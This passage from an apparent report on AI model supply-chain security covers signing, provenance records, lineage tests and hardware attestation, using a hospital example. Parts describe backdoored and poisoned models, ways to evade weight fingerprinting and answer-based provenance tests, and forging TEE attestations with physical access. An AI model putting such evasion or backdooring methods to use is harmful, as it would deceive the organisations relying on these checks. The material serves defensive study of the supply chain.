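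Kaggle can stop outsiders from signing on behalf of Meta's account, but users still have to know which account is Meta's, because a look-alike account would get the same "signed" label for its own uploads. OpenSSF's description of the Kaggle prototype is therefore too optimistic when it says users will no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account.

So the hospital has to learn A's identity through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as A's own website or a contract. NVIDIA, for instance, supplies its certificate from its own server. The hospital also has to notice whose signature it is checking. NVIDIA shows a "signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta made. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so a user who verifies this one learns that NVIDIA published these files, but has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right ones from Meta.

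Automatic signing also removes the protection of keeping the signing key separate from the hub account. If the hub signs every upload as whoever is logged in, a thief with C's password can get a valid signature too. And if the hub itself vouches for its users' identities, as OpenSSF suggests, an attacker who controls the hub may be able to sign as any user. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only if the signer's identity doesn't depend on the hub and the user checks the signature, so CoSAI's paper overstates the protection when it says that signing "completely" eliminates this risk.

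With C, even a perfect identity check would achieve little, because the hospital might know for certain which volunteer signed the file and still have no idea whether that person is careful or honest.

### What signing is still good for

The most immediate benefit is that the hospital can detect later changes to a file it has approved, but Kliukovkin points out two ways around a careless check. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so the software has to treat a missing signature as a failure, not just print a warning. The attacker can also substitute an older model that A did sign, perhaps one with a known flaw. To prevent that, the hospital has to specify the exact version, or better still the exact hash, as well as the signer.

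Signatures also help to establish who is responsible. If investigators find a backdoor in a file that A signed, they know to start with A's training, and A can't easily blame the hub or a volunteer further along, though it could still say that somebody stole its account. If the bad file has no signature from A, that supports A's defence. CoSAI's paper claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence", which seems wrong, because a signature on a faulty model is evidence against the company that signed it.

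If a thief signs a model with A's account, the public log will contain an entry that A didn't make, and the thief can't erase it. A will find out only if someone at A watches the log.

Finally, A can withdraw a bad release by publishing its hash. Anyone with a copy can then check whether theirs is affected, even if the file was renamed or came from another site. Revoking a long-lived key also casts doubt on every good release signed with it. On PyPI in 2023, 18.5% of signatures came from keys that their owners had since revoked. With Sigstore, the signer has no long-lived key to revoke, so the hospital would instead block the hash or stop accepting the signer.

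The published hash wouldn't match C's compressed copy, however, so the hospital would have to know that its file descended from the bad release.

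## What provenance records contain and how far they can be trusted

The hospital could trace C's file back to a bad release by A if someone had recorded where the file came from. A provenance record lists the inputs, steps and people that produced a model or dataset. A full record for C's file would show that A trained a model on a specific collection of web text, B trained it further on a specific set of clinical letters, and C used a specific program to round the weights to 4 bits.

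An inventory lists what a system contains, while a provenance record also describes how the system was made and who made it. The usual inventory for ordinary software is the software bill of materials (SBOM). An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. Most AIBOM formats also have fields for origins, so one file can be both an inventory and a provenance record.

A model card is the page that describes a model on a hub. It mainly covers behaviour and intended use, whereas an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) presents supply-chain information in a form that software can read (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*).

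A signature on any of these documents has the same limits as a signature on a model. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, explains that a signature covers an SBOM's source and integrity but not its accuracy or completeness.

### Lineage as a graph

A model's lineage is the set of models and datasets it came from, and the easiest way to picture it is as a graph. Each model or dataset is a point, and each arrow is a step that turned one into another:

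- A's web text → A's model (pretraining)
- A's model → B's model (fine-tuning)
- B's clinical letters → B's model (fine-tuning)
- B's model → C's file (quantization)

A's model is the parent of B's, and a model's descendants are all the models reachable from it by following the arrows. Some models have several parents, because hobbyists and companies often merge models by averaging their weights.

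People disagree about which steps make one model a derivative of another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights and is then trained, quantized or merged. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. That definition leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers without copying any weights. The G7 list described below includes distillation. The wider definition is better for security because a model can pick up bad behaviour as well as good from another's answers.

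Each point also has to identify an exact version, which a hash does. "A's model" is ambiguous if A has published five models, and public datasets change too.

### The G7 list, applied to the hospital's model

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of "minimum elements" for an AIBOM, which it calls an SBOM for AI. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, in addition to those for ordinary software. The table sorts the 50 elements by what the hospital could learn about its own system.

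| Cluster (number of elements) | The hospital can fill in or check | A, B or C can only assert | Probably nobody recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10): the record itself | Author's signature, format, date | That C's file derives from B's model | – |
| System-level properties (9): the whole AI system | Components, data flow, intended use | What outside suppliers do with data | – |
| Models (13) | Hash, size and architecture of C's file | Parent models, training methods, known weaknesses | C's exact compression settings |
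| Dataset properties (10) | Almost nothing | Contents, hashes and sources of A's and B's data | Who wrote each web page |
| Infrastructure (2): what the system runs on | Its own software and hardware | Parts lists from hardware makers | – |
| Security properties (4) | Certificates and published advisories | B's access controls, A's data filtering | How C protected the computer that did the work |
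| Key performance indicators (2) | Uptime and speed | A's and B's scores for resisting manipulation | The same scores after compression |

The hospital can best document the parts it built, which it has least reason to worry about. In the models cluster, it can compute the hash of C's file itself. The parent model matters more here but has no element of its own, so it goes into "model description" with the model's abilities and limitations. No element is specifically for compression either, so C would have to mention it there, and a volunteer who did the work one evening may not have kept the settings.

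The datasets cluster covers where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. B could provide all of this for its clinical letters, along with a hash, but the hospital couldn't check the information because B can hardly share other hospitals' patient letters. The hash would still be useful because, if B published it now, B couldn't later substitute a cleaner collection and claim to have used it all along.

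A is in a harder position. It might truthfully write "public web pages, collected in March" and even keep the address of each page, but nobody recorded who wrote the pages or why, and an attacker's 250 documents would be among them.

The working group itself says that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Doing so helps with flaws that somebody has already found and announced, but not with a backdoor that only the attacker knows about.

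Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs from 2021 to 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that there was a lot to like in the clusters, but that many are "hard to measure or even hard to define" in a way that different organisations would share (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). *Driving AI Transparency*, a June policy memo by Friedman and Leiserson (2026), gives "security controls" and "model input-output properties" as examples of open-ended fields. The G7's examples of security controls range from encryption and physical controls to training a model to resist manipulation. If the hospital asks B about its security controls, B could therefore truthfully write "access controls" because its staff have passwords.

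Friedman and Leiserson also object that the elements are voluntary, so the list can't set a minimum for every supplier (though laws may separately require some of this documentation). They would start with a shorter list of things suppliers can state consistently today, such as name, version, licence, hash, supplier and parent model. They keep data origins on a second list because these are hard to capture and exchange consistently. Many of the largest commercial developers also treat this information as a trade secret, but Friedman and Leiserson don't think that justifies leaving the fields out.

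They address secrecy by making the supplier record the gap as a "known unknown". Under CISA's similar 2026 guidance for SBOMs, the author should state whether a missing item is unknown or withheld. This distinction would help the hospital more than most of the 50 elements. If C writes "unknown" for the training data, C never had the information. If B writes "withheld", the hospital can ask for it in a contract. A blank could mean either, or that there was nothing to report.

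### How complete the records on Hugging Face are

Hugging Face lets publishers tag a model with its licence, its base model (the parent) and its training datasets. All three tags are optional, and most publishers skip them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, based on a query of every public model on the hub in August 2025. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites a smaller count by Horwitz and others, and *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites another from an older analysis. Erfan and colleagues looked only at models with more than 100 downloads.

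| Models studied | State a licence | Name a base model | Name training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,922,385 public models (Jewitt and colleagues) | – | 29.6% | 7.1% |
| 63,000 models (Horwitz and others) | 8% | 30.2% | – |
| 159,000 models (older analysis) | 32% | – | 14% |
| 97,940 models with over 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues) | 73.1% | – | 39.4% |

The base-model figures make the records look less complete than they are, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. The licence figures vary so much that the studies must have chosen different kinds of models or counted different things. More popular models seem to have better records. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a model card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, though the cards varied greatly in quality.

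A field can also be filled in without containing useful information. Erfan and colleagues ran an automatic AIBOM generator on their 97,940 models. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful, and the rest were placeholders. Fewer than 10% of the AIBOMs included any assessment of safety risks.

The generator probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that roughly 60% described uses the model was not meant for. Publishers who describe unsuitable uses surely sometimes mention suitable ones too, in ordinary sentences that the generator didn't pick up.

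Licence details often get lost from one step of the supply chain to the next, including copyright notices that could help trace a model back to its sources. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use provided that the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. Nearly 96% lacked the licence text. Among models trained on datasets that came with both, only 27.6% kept the dataset's copyright notice.

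### Whether the records are accurate

It is easy to count how many provenance records are complete, but checking whether they are accurate requires independent evidence. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the parent models declared on Hugging Face are wrong. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers have to take a model card at face value, because nothing stops the publisher from lying.

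Honest publishers make mistakes too. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 distinct dataset names from model cards and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub. Many of the names were incomplete. Model configuration files often name a parent model too, but according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), people enter these names by hand or software exports them, and they may not match any public model. A name might instead point to a folder on the model author's own computer.

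*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) removed the tags from model cards and searched the remaining text for the parent's name. The text named the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, almost always as the first model mentioned. This is useful for filling in missing tags, but a dishonest publisher can write a false name in the text as easily as in the tag.

### Testing descent from the weights

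The hospital doesn't have to rely entirely on what C says about C's file, because weights carry traces of their origin. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts from random numbers, and two separate runs end in very different places even if the architecture is identical. Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly from where they were. If u and v are lists of weights from the same positions in two models, their cosine similarity is

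cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v is again the sum of the entry-by-entry products and ‖u‖ the length of u. The result is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for models trained separately.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that uses this measure and three others. It samples fixed positions in a model, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte file. It also works on files like C's. A 4-bit GGUF copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

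They tested the tool on models whose makers had documented the parents elsewhere. It chose the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models they scored, and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With samples this small, even if the comparisons were all independent, a tool that missed 20% of relatives would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right, and the actual false alarm rate could be nearly 3%.

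Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit works on similar principles. It first compares the models' configuration files and, if those are inconclusive, compares the weights in five ways, including the relationships between the numbers that represent each token. On 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 not, it made four mistakes, all involving drastic changes such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. It made none on fine-tuned or quantized models. All four mistakes appear to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would make its miss rate about 7% (4 of 55).

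Cisco says the kit can classify two models as related from identical architecture specifications alone, without looking at the weights, but it also says that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights. Anyone can copy a configuration file, so a hospital that suspects foul play should insist on comparing the weights.

A high similarity score needs a baseline too. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied having derived its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, about 0.3 to 0.7. That comparison makes the score much stronger evidence of derivation, though still not proof.

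If the hospital runs such a test and C's file matches A's model, C has told the truth about the family, but the file may still be dangerous. An attacker can pass the test by downloading A's real model and adding a backdoor to it, which is also the easiest way to make a backdoored model. The added training might not show up in the result. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, one ordinary fine-tune had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, and the tool misclassified it as a mere copy in a different number format. They add that at 4 bits, rounding hides the difference between a plain copy and a light fine-tune. The hospital therefore couldn't tell from the score whether C had done extra training, or perhaps even whether the file included B's fine-tuning.

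The hospital learns more from a failed match. If C claims to have compressed a descendant of A's model but the weights don't resemble A's, either C is wrong or the tool can't handle the changes. For instance, the modelDNA tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B because its makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. A distilled model would also fail to match, because distillation copies no weights.

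Reordering or rotating a model's internal units can hide the model's origin, just as reordering hid backdoors from comparisons of weights. Some statistics stay the same after both changes, and the tool checks those as well. They include the singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. But Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool would stop a determined opponent, and other researchers have defeated fingerprints that people thought were robust.

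### Testing descent from the answers

An API customer can't compare weights but can compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model g and a possible parent f the same T random prompts, x₁ to x_T, and record only the first token of each answer. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

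μ = (number of prompts with f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)) / T.

Unrelated models often agree, so no fixed value of μ proves descent. The tester also measures how often g agrees with several control models that aren't its parents. If g agrees with f significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that g descends from f.

In a test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were real. These are good results for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a company facing an accusation would not accept one error in every ten or twenty reported pairs.

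*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) chooses its questions more carefully, keeping only multiple-choice questions on which the parent firmly picks a wrong answer that few unrelated models pick. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of the parent matched the parent's answers 39 times, and an unrelated model matched them 10 times. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. The tester needs detailed access to the parent but only ordinary text answers from the suspect.

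These tests may not reliably distinguish a parent from its siblings. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs to identify the exact parent in all 22 cases tested, with close relatives among the candidates. The sample is small, and many APIs don't reveal these probabilities.

Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the supplier isn't trying to evade the test. An evasive supplier could add noise to the model's answers or train the model until it no longer resembles its parent. So these methods are best at finding relatives that a supplier didn't declare but also didn't try to hide.

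### Cursor and Kimi

Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor launched on 19 March 2026, is a well-documented example of a product with an undeclared parent model. Cursor's announcement presented it as the company's own and did not mention that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor was already a prominent company, which investors had valued at $29.3 billion.

The omission lasted a few hours. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer called Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in responses from Cursor's API. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to employees of Moonshot, Kimi's maker. The reports agree on what happened next. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base and said that the base accounted for about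 a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi and promised to do so next time. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial arrangement.

Cursor had permission, and nobody showed that Kimi K2.5 was unsafe, but customers were left less able to protect themselves. If someone had announced a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 that afternoon, a hospital using Composer 2 to write software would have had no reason to think it was affected.

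The discovery also depended on luck. If Cursor had changed the internal name, outsiders would have needed a test based on the model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues warn that their method can miss a related model after heavy further training, and Robinson says Cursor had done three-quarters of the training itself.

Cursor has since become more open about the parent model. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Composer 2.5, launched in May, uses the same Kimi version. Cursor also described the training of Composer 2 in a paper. It still hasn't disclosed the further data it trained on, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Customers can now trace Composer to Kimi but not to Cursor's datasets.

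### A true record of a poisoned model

Suppose everyone in the hospital's chain is honest and thorough. A trained its model on a public dataset, and its record gives the dataset's name, version, hash, licence and source. B and C filled in their parts just as carefully, and all three signed. But before A downloaded the dataset, an attacker slipped 250 poisoned documents into it.

Every statement in the record is true, and the hash matches because it was computed from the poisoned version. The hospital could confirm each link in the chain and still install a model with a backdoor, because A can't record a fact it doesn't know. If a build system wrote the record automatically, the record would be harder to falsify, but the poisoned documents would still enter the training data.

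The record becomes valuable on the day that somebody finds the documents. An investigator can then proceed as follows:

1. Work out which versions of the dataset contain the poisoned documents, and list their hashes.
2. Search all available records for models trained on those versions, which turns up A's model.
3. Follow the arrows from A's model to its children, and from them to theirs, until there are no more. This turns up B's model and C's file.
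4. Warn everyone who uses any of these models.

The hospital gets its warning even though C's file shares no hash with A's model and may not have A's name on it. Without the records, it might take months to connect the two, if anyone did at all. Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing newly identified risks, and CISA says that organisations with SBOMs can respond to new vulnerabilities much faster.

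The investigator ends up with a list of suspects, some of which may be harmless. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, so B's fine-tuning might have weakened this one. If the poisoned documents reveal the trigger, the hospital can test for the backdoor by putting the trigger into a few patient notes and comparing the summaries with the notes. This is much easier than searching for an unknown trigger.

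A single missing link in the records hides everything beyond it from the search. Jewitt and colleagues tried to connect models to datasets this way, counting a model as connected if it or any of its ancestors named an identifiable dataset. They started with the 148,729 models that had at least one "like" on Hugging Face and added their ancestors, for a total of 152,246. They could connect 39,942, or about 26%. An investigator tracing a poisoned dataset therefore could not tell from the tags whether any of the other 74% depended on it.

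Incomplete records also make it risky to conclude that a model is safe. According to CISA's guidance, if an SBOM doesn't list a component, users should be able to infer that a flaw in that component doesn't affect them. If B used three datasets but its record names only two, the hospital would wrongly infer that a flaw in the third doesn't affect it.

Fingerprint tests can reveal some links between models that provenance records omit. After A's withdrawal notice, the hospital could compare C's file with A's model even if C had never mentioned A, and a company could check every model it runs. Cisco and Nikolić and colleagues both have this use in mind. The tests detect shared weights or similar behavior, but they can't identify the datasets a model was trained on.

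For datasets, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that A commit to its training data in advance. A would hash every document, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree like the one in Sigstore's log, and publish the single value at the top. When someone later identifies a poisoned document, A can prove that it was in the collection by supplying the few hashes that connect it to the published value. A can also prove that a document was absent, for example by sorting the hashes before building the tree and then showing the two adjacent hashes that the missing one would fall between. The rest of the data can stay secret, so a developer that treats its data as a trade secret could still answer the hospital's question. The published value commits A to a list of documents, but it doesn't prove that A trained the model on that list and nothing else.

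## What attestations by machines and build systems add

If B writes in a provenance record that it trained its model on certain letters, the hospital has only B's word. An attestation is a signed statement, by an identified party or machine, about how somebody made or ran something. B's record is an attestation if B signs it, but the hospital would learn more from a statement that B couldn't have written.

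A build system could supply one. It is a service that turns source files into finished software, or training data into a model, and it can automatically record what each job did. Some processors can also sign a statement about the code they run, which is called a hardware attestation. For B's fine-tuning run, the options look like this:

| Signer | What the statement covers | Whom the hospital has to trust |
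|---|---|---|
| An employee of B | Whatever the employee writes | The employee, and anyone at B who could mislead them |
| A build system | The script, input files and output file of one job | The company that runs the system, and its administrators |
| A processor | The code that ran in a protected area, and the hashes that this code computed | The chip's maker, the people who checked the code, and anyone with physical access to the machine |

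### Statements by build systems

The main standard for these statements is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. At level 1 a provenance record exists, but it is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2 the build platform writes and signs the record, so B's staff can't simply type in a false one. At level 3 the platform must also stop jobs from affecting one another and keep its signing key away from the steps that customers define. Otherwise B's training script might be able to steal the key and sign a false account of its own run.

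SLSA describes single jobs, and the in-toto framework can connect them. The hospital could use in-toto to require that A did the pretraining, B fine-tuned A's output and C compressed B's. Its software would then reject a file if somebody else had done a step or the steps had happened in a different order. In-toto came from New York University's engineering school. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees much of the open-source software behind cloud computing, gave it "graduated" status in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025).

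Google proposed applying SLSA to models in 2023, arguing that training is a kind of build and training data a kind of dependency. Its experimental tool was for smaller models, and the existing build services it recommended suited only models that train without GPUs, which rules out A's. The abstract of a conference talk published by OpenSSF (2026) still described AI models as outside SLSA, in-toto and SBOMs, although the speakers had built a pipeline that combined such tools. *AIBoMGen* (2026), from Ghent University, describes a prototype training platform that observes each job and signs in-toto attestations about the data, the model and the software. The prototype reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added almost no time.

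In the Ghent design, the platform is a neutral third party. B could perhaps rent one, but a developer as large as A probably trains in its own data centres. SLSA also counts a company's internal build system as a hosted platform, so A could in principle reach level 3 on a system its own engineers run. The signed record would then protect the hospital from one rogue employee at A, but not from A itself.

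### How a chip attests to a computation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation and can attest to it. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system isn't supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) attributes the appeal of TEEs to a separation of roles, in which a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

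The attestation works as follows, in the vocabulary of SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft that extends SLSA to the machines on which builds run:

1. The chip hashes the code as it loads into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
2. The code runs. It can also hash its own inputs and outputs and hand those hashes to the chip.
3. The chip puts the measurement and the other hashes into a short document, the quote, and signs it with a secret attestation key.
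4. The verifier, which could be the hospital's software, checks the signature and the certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the key.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of code that the hospital has decided to accept.

The last step depends on people, because the hospital can't interpret a measurement until somebody has read the code, decided that it does what it should and computed its hash. This is still much better than inspecting weights, because programmers can read training code. But the measurement also covers the software libraries the code uses, which are much longer, and nobody will read all of them for one hospital.

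A mathematical proof that the training took place wouldn't require trust in a chip maker, but Liang, Guo and colleagues think proving a full training run would take too much computation to be practical for models of this kind (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026).

### Binding B's data, code and weights together

Suppose B rents a server with a TEE. It loads A's weights, the clinical letters and a published training program, and when the program finishes, the chip signs

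quote = Sign(m, H(A's weights), H(letters), H(settings), H(B's weights)),

where m is the measurement of the training program and H(…) is a hash. The hospital compares m with its reference value, the first hash with the one A published, and the last with the hash of B's model. It can't recompute H(letters) without the letters, but it can check that B's provenance record gives the same value.

One signature needs to cover all five values. If B signed each hash separately, it could sign the hash of clean letters and the hash of a model trained on different ones. Here a known program computed both hashes during the run that trained the model on the letters. The program also has to hash each file while reading it into memory, or somebody could swap the file between hashing and training.

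The same method could cover C's work, which B's signature can't. A quote could bind together the hash of B's weights, the compression program and the hash of C's file. Compression is probably the easiest step in the chain to attest, since it takes far less computing than training and can run on a single machine.

### Laminator and Atlas

In *LAMINATOR*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built such a system on an Intel server processor. Separate programs run inside TEEs to train models, test their accuracy, describe datasets and answer queries. The verifier has a list of the kinds of statement each measured program may issue, so nobody can use the accuracy program to issue a statement about training.

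They tried it on six models, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, that classified census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Producing the attestation added at most 0.32% to the time that training took inside the same TEE, so this figure excludes any slowdown from the TEE itself. Training was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU. A film-review model with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours.

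A model with 70 billion parameters is nearly 5,000 times the size of their largest, but attestation should still add little time. Signing took 15 to 31 milliseconds regardless of model size, and hashing accounted for the rest of the extra time. Hashing 2 terabytes would take about 17 minutes, which would hardly matter in a training run that lasts for weeks. The difficulty is getting a large training run into protected hardware at all.

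Laminator attests to one computation at a time. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system for the whole chain. The system runs each step in a TEE that protects an entire virtual machine, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a record of the step. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace B's model back to A's data if A took part. The records go into an append-only log based on Sigstore's. Before a new step starts, the verifier checks each input's signer and hash, then the hardware evidence, then the input's ancestry.

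Atlas's test cases were fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, and fine-tuning search-ranking models built on two language models with about 2 billion parameters each. Training took less than 8% longer in every case. The paper calls these results preliminary and doesn't break them down by model. Atlas also did not fully cover GPUs, and the paper leaves distributed training, in which many machines work on one model, for later.

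### Larger models

There is no public register of attested workloads, so it is hard to say which is the largest. For training, Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, cites work by Chrapek and others, who fine-tuned models such as Meta's Llama 2 inside Intel TEEs with a performance loss of less than 10%. Llama 2 comes in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and Atlas doesn't give the size they used. They aimed to keep the model and data confidential, which is different from proving to an outsider which data went into the weights.

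Protected hardware for larger jobs is commercially available. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with its own protected mode, shipped in 2023, and in May 2025 Google announced protected machines with H100s for training and running models. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents an attestation framework for large generative models that covers work split between a CPU and a GPU.

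Other designs do most of the computation outside the TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full-scale training inside a TEE is often impractical for large models. In its design, a TEE on the CPU holds the random numbers and the checking code, an untrusted GPU does most of the arithmetic, and the TEE recomputes a random sample of the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The provider trains at full speed and records hashes of the intermediate states, and a TEE later repeats parts of the work. B might find this easier to arrange than fully protected training.

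No developer appears to have publicly attested the pretraining of a large foundation model. Pretraining such a model would run on thousands of chips at once, and the SLSA draft has only the word "TODO" where it should discuss builds spread over several machines.

Serving a finished model to users is easier to attest because each group of machines only has to hold one copy of the model. In the design from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the weights once, at startup, and signs the result. For every answer, it then signs a hash covering the provider's standing instructions, the user's input, the signed statement about the weights, and the output. The hospital could recompute the hashes of its own note and of the summary it got back.

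An API customer would benefit most, because it could compare the hashes from month to month to see whether the provider had changed the model. If an outside auditor had tested weights with a certain hash, the hospital could also check that the same weights produced its summaries, without the provider having to hand over the weights.

Duddu and colleagues measured the time needed to attest to single answers and found an overhead of 39% to 3,955%. Their smallest model answered in under a millisecond, so the 29 milliseconds that attestation took was a large overhead in percentage terms. They suggest having the chip attest once to a signing key, which the program then uses for every answer. By their timings, this cuts the overhead to between 17% and 117%. (Their table gives 0.17% to 1.17%, apparently because it lists ratios as percentages.) In most cases, the largest part of the remaining overhead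 came from hashing the model again for each answer, which hashing it once at startup avoids. For a language model that takes three seconds to write a summary, an extra 30 milliseconds would add 1%.

Goodin (2025) reports in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Meta uses AMD's version of a TEE to protect AI features in WhatsApp, which may make it the largest such service by number of users. Anthropic has outlined the possibility of protecting confidential chats with TEEs. Both seem mainly meant to keep conversations private, which a provider can do without telling users which weights produced the answers.

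### A gate that checks the claims

An attestation is only useful if someone checks it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, dataset and software package must pass before an organisation uses it. The developer supplies training claims, which cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. It also supplies release claims, which include the file format, whether the package contains code, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs. The training claims are signed in-toto attestations that include the model's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

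The gate rejects unsafe file formats, checks any signatures and attestations, and scans for malicious code. An organisation can also give it the results of loading the model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. If evidence is missing, it quarantines the model rather than blocking it. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no identified signer, and its format can run code on loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If a sandbox run then shows unexpected network connections, the gate can block the model.

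Tan and colleagues propose the design and give one example and a plan for testing, but they report no results. They intend to try the gate on a known attack that used a look-alike of a PyTorch package, on malicious files that other researchers collected from Hugging Face, and on models with backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of an attack's steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on that measure, so their planned count of false alarms on clean models will matter at least as much.

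Few publishers on Hugging Face sign anything today, so the hospital's gate would probably quarantine C's file along with most of the harmless models. Someone in IT would then have to approve exceptions by hand, with little evidence, and would probably get used to approving them.

Tan and colleagues accept that their checks can't fully detect subtle backdoors, so they would also give every model as few permissions as possible, restrict its access to files and the network, and log what it does. Those limits could stop a backdoored model from sending patient notes to an attacker, but not from leaving an allergy out of a summary, because the model has to be allowed to write the summary.

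### Forged hardware attestations

A hardware attestation can be trusted only if the attestation key stays secret. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to a server can obtain the key using second-hand equipment that costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers attached a device that observed the encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and its memory, and recovered the key from that traffic.

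They could then sign attestations for code that had never run in a TEE. The machine they took the key from was fully up to date and had Intel's trusted status, so a verifier that rejects outdated machines would have accepted the forgeries. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own and ran a language-model application that still passed the check despite having no protection. AMD's TEE also failed to protect secret keys from the same kind of device.

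The chipmakers mostly replied that they had never promised to prevent such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security, together with controls such as Intel's TEE, reduces the risk to its GPUs. This is weak reassurance because the researchers had just forged attestations from Intel's TEE. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption in existing chips. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that complete protection would add significantly to the cost of servers.

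Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to address. The chipmakers' technical documents do state the limit, but customers could easily miss it. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations making confusing or false statements about what TEEs protect against, and quoted NVIDIA itself promising protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers".

An attacker needs a short time alone with the machine and control of its operating system. The company that operates a server has both, and a dishonest technician might get them. Goodin adds that a government might be able to order a cloud company to carry out the attack, though this is unclear. A thief who has only C's password can't carry out the attack remotely.

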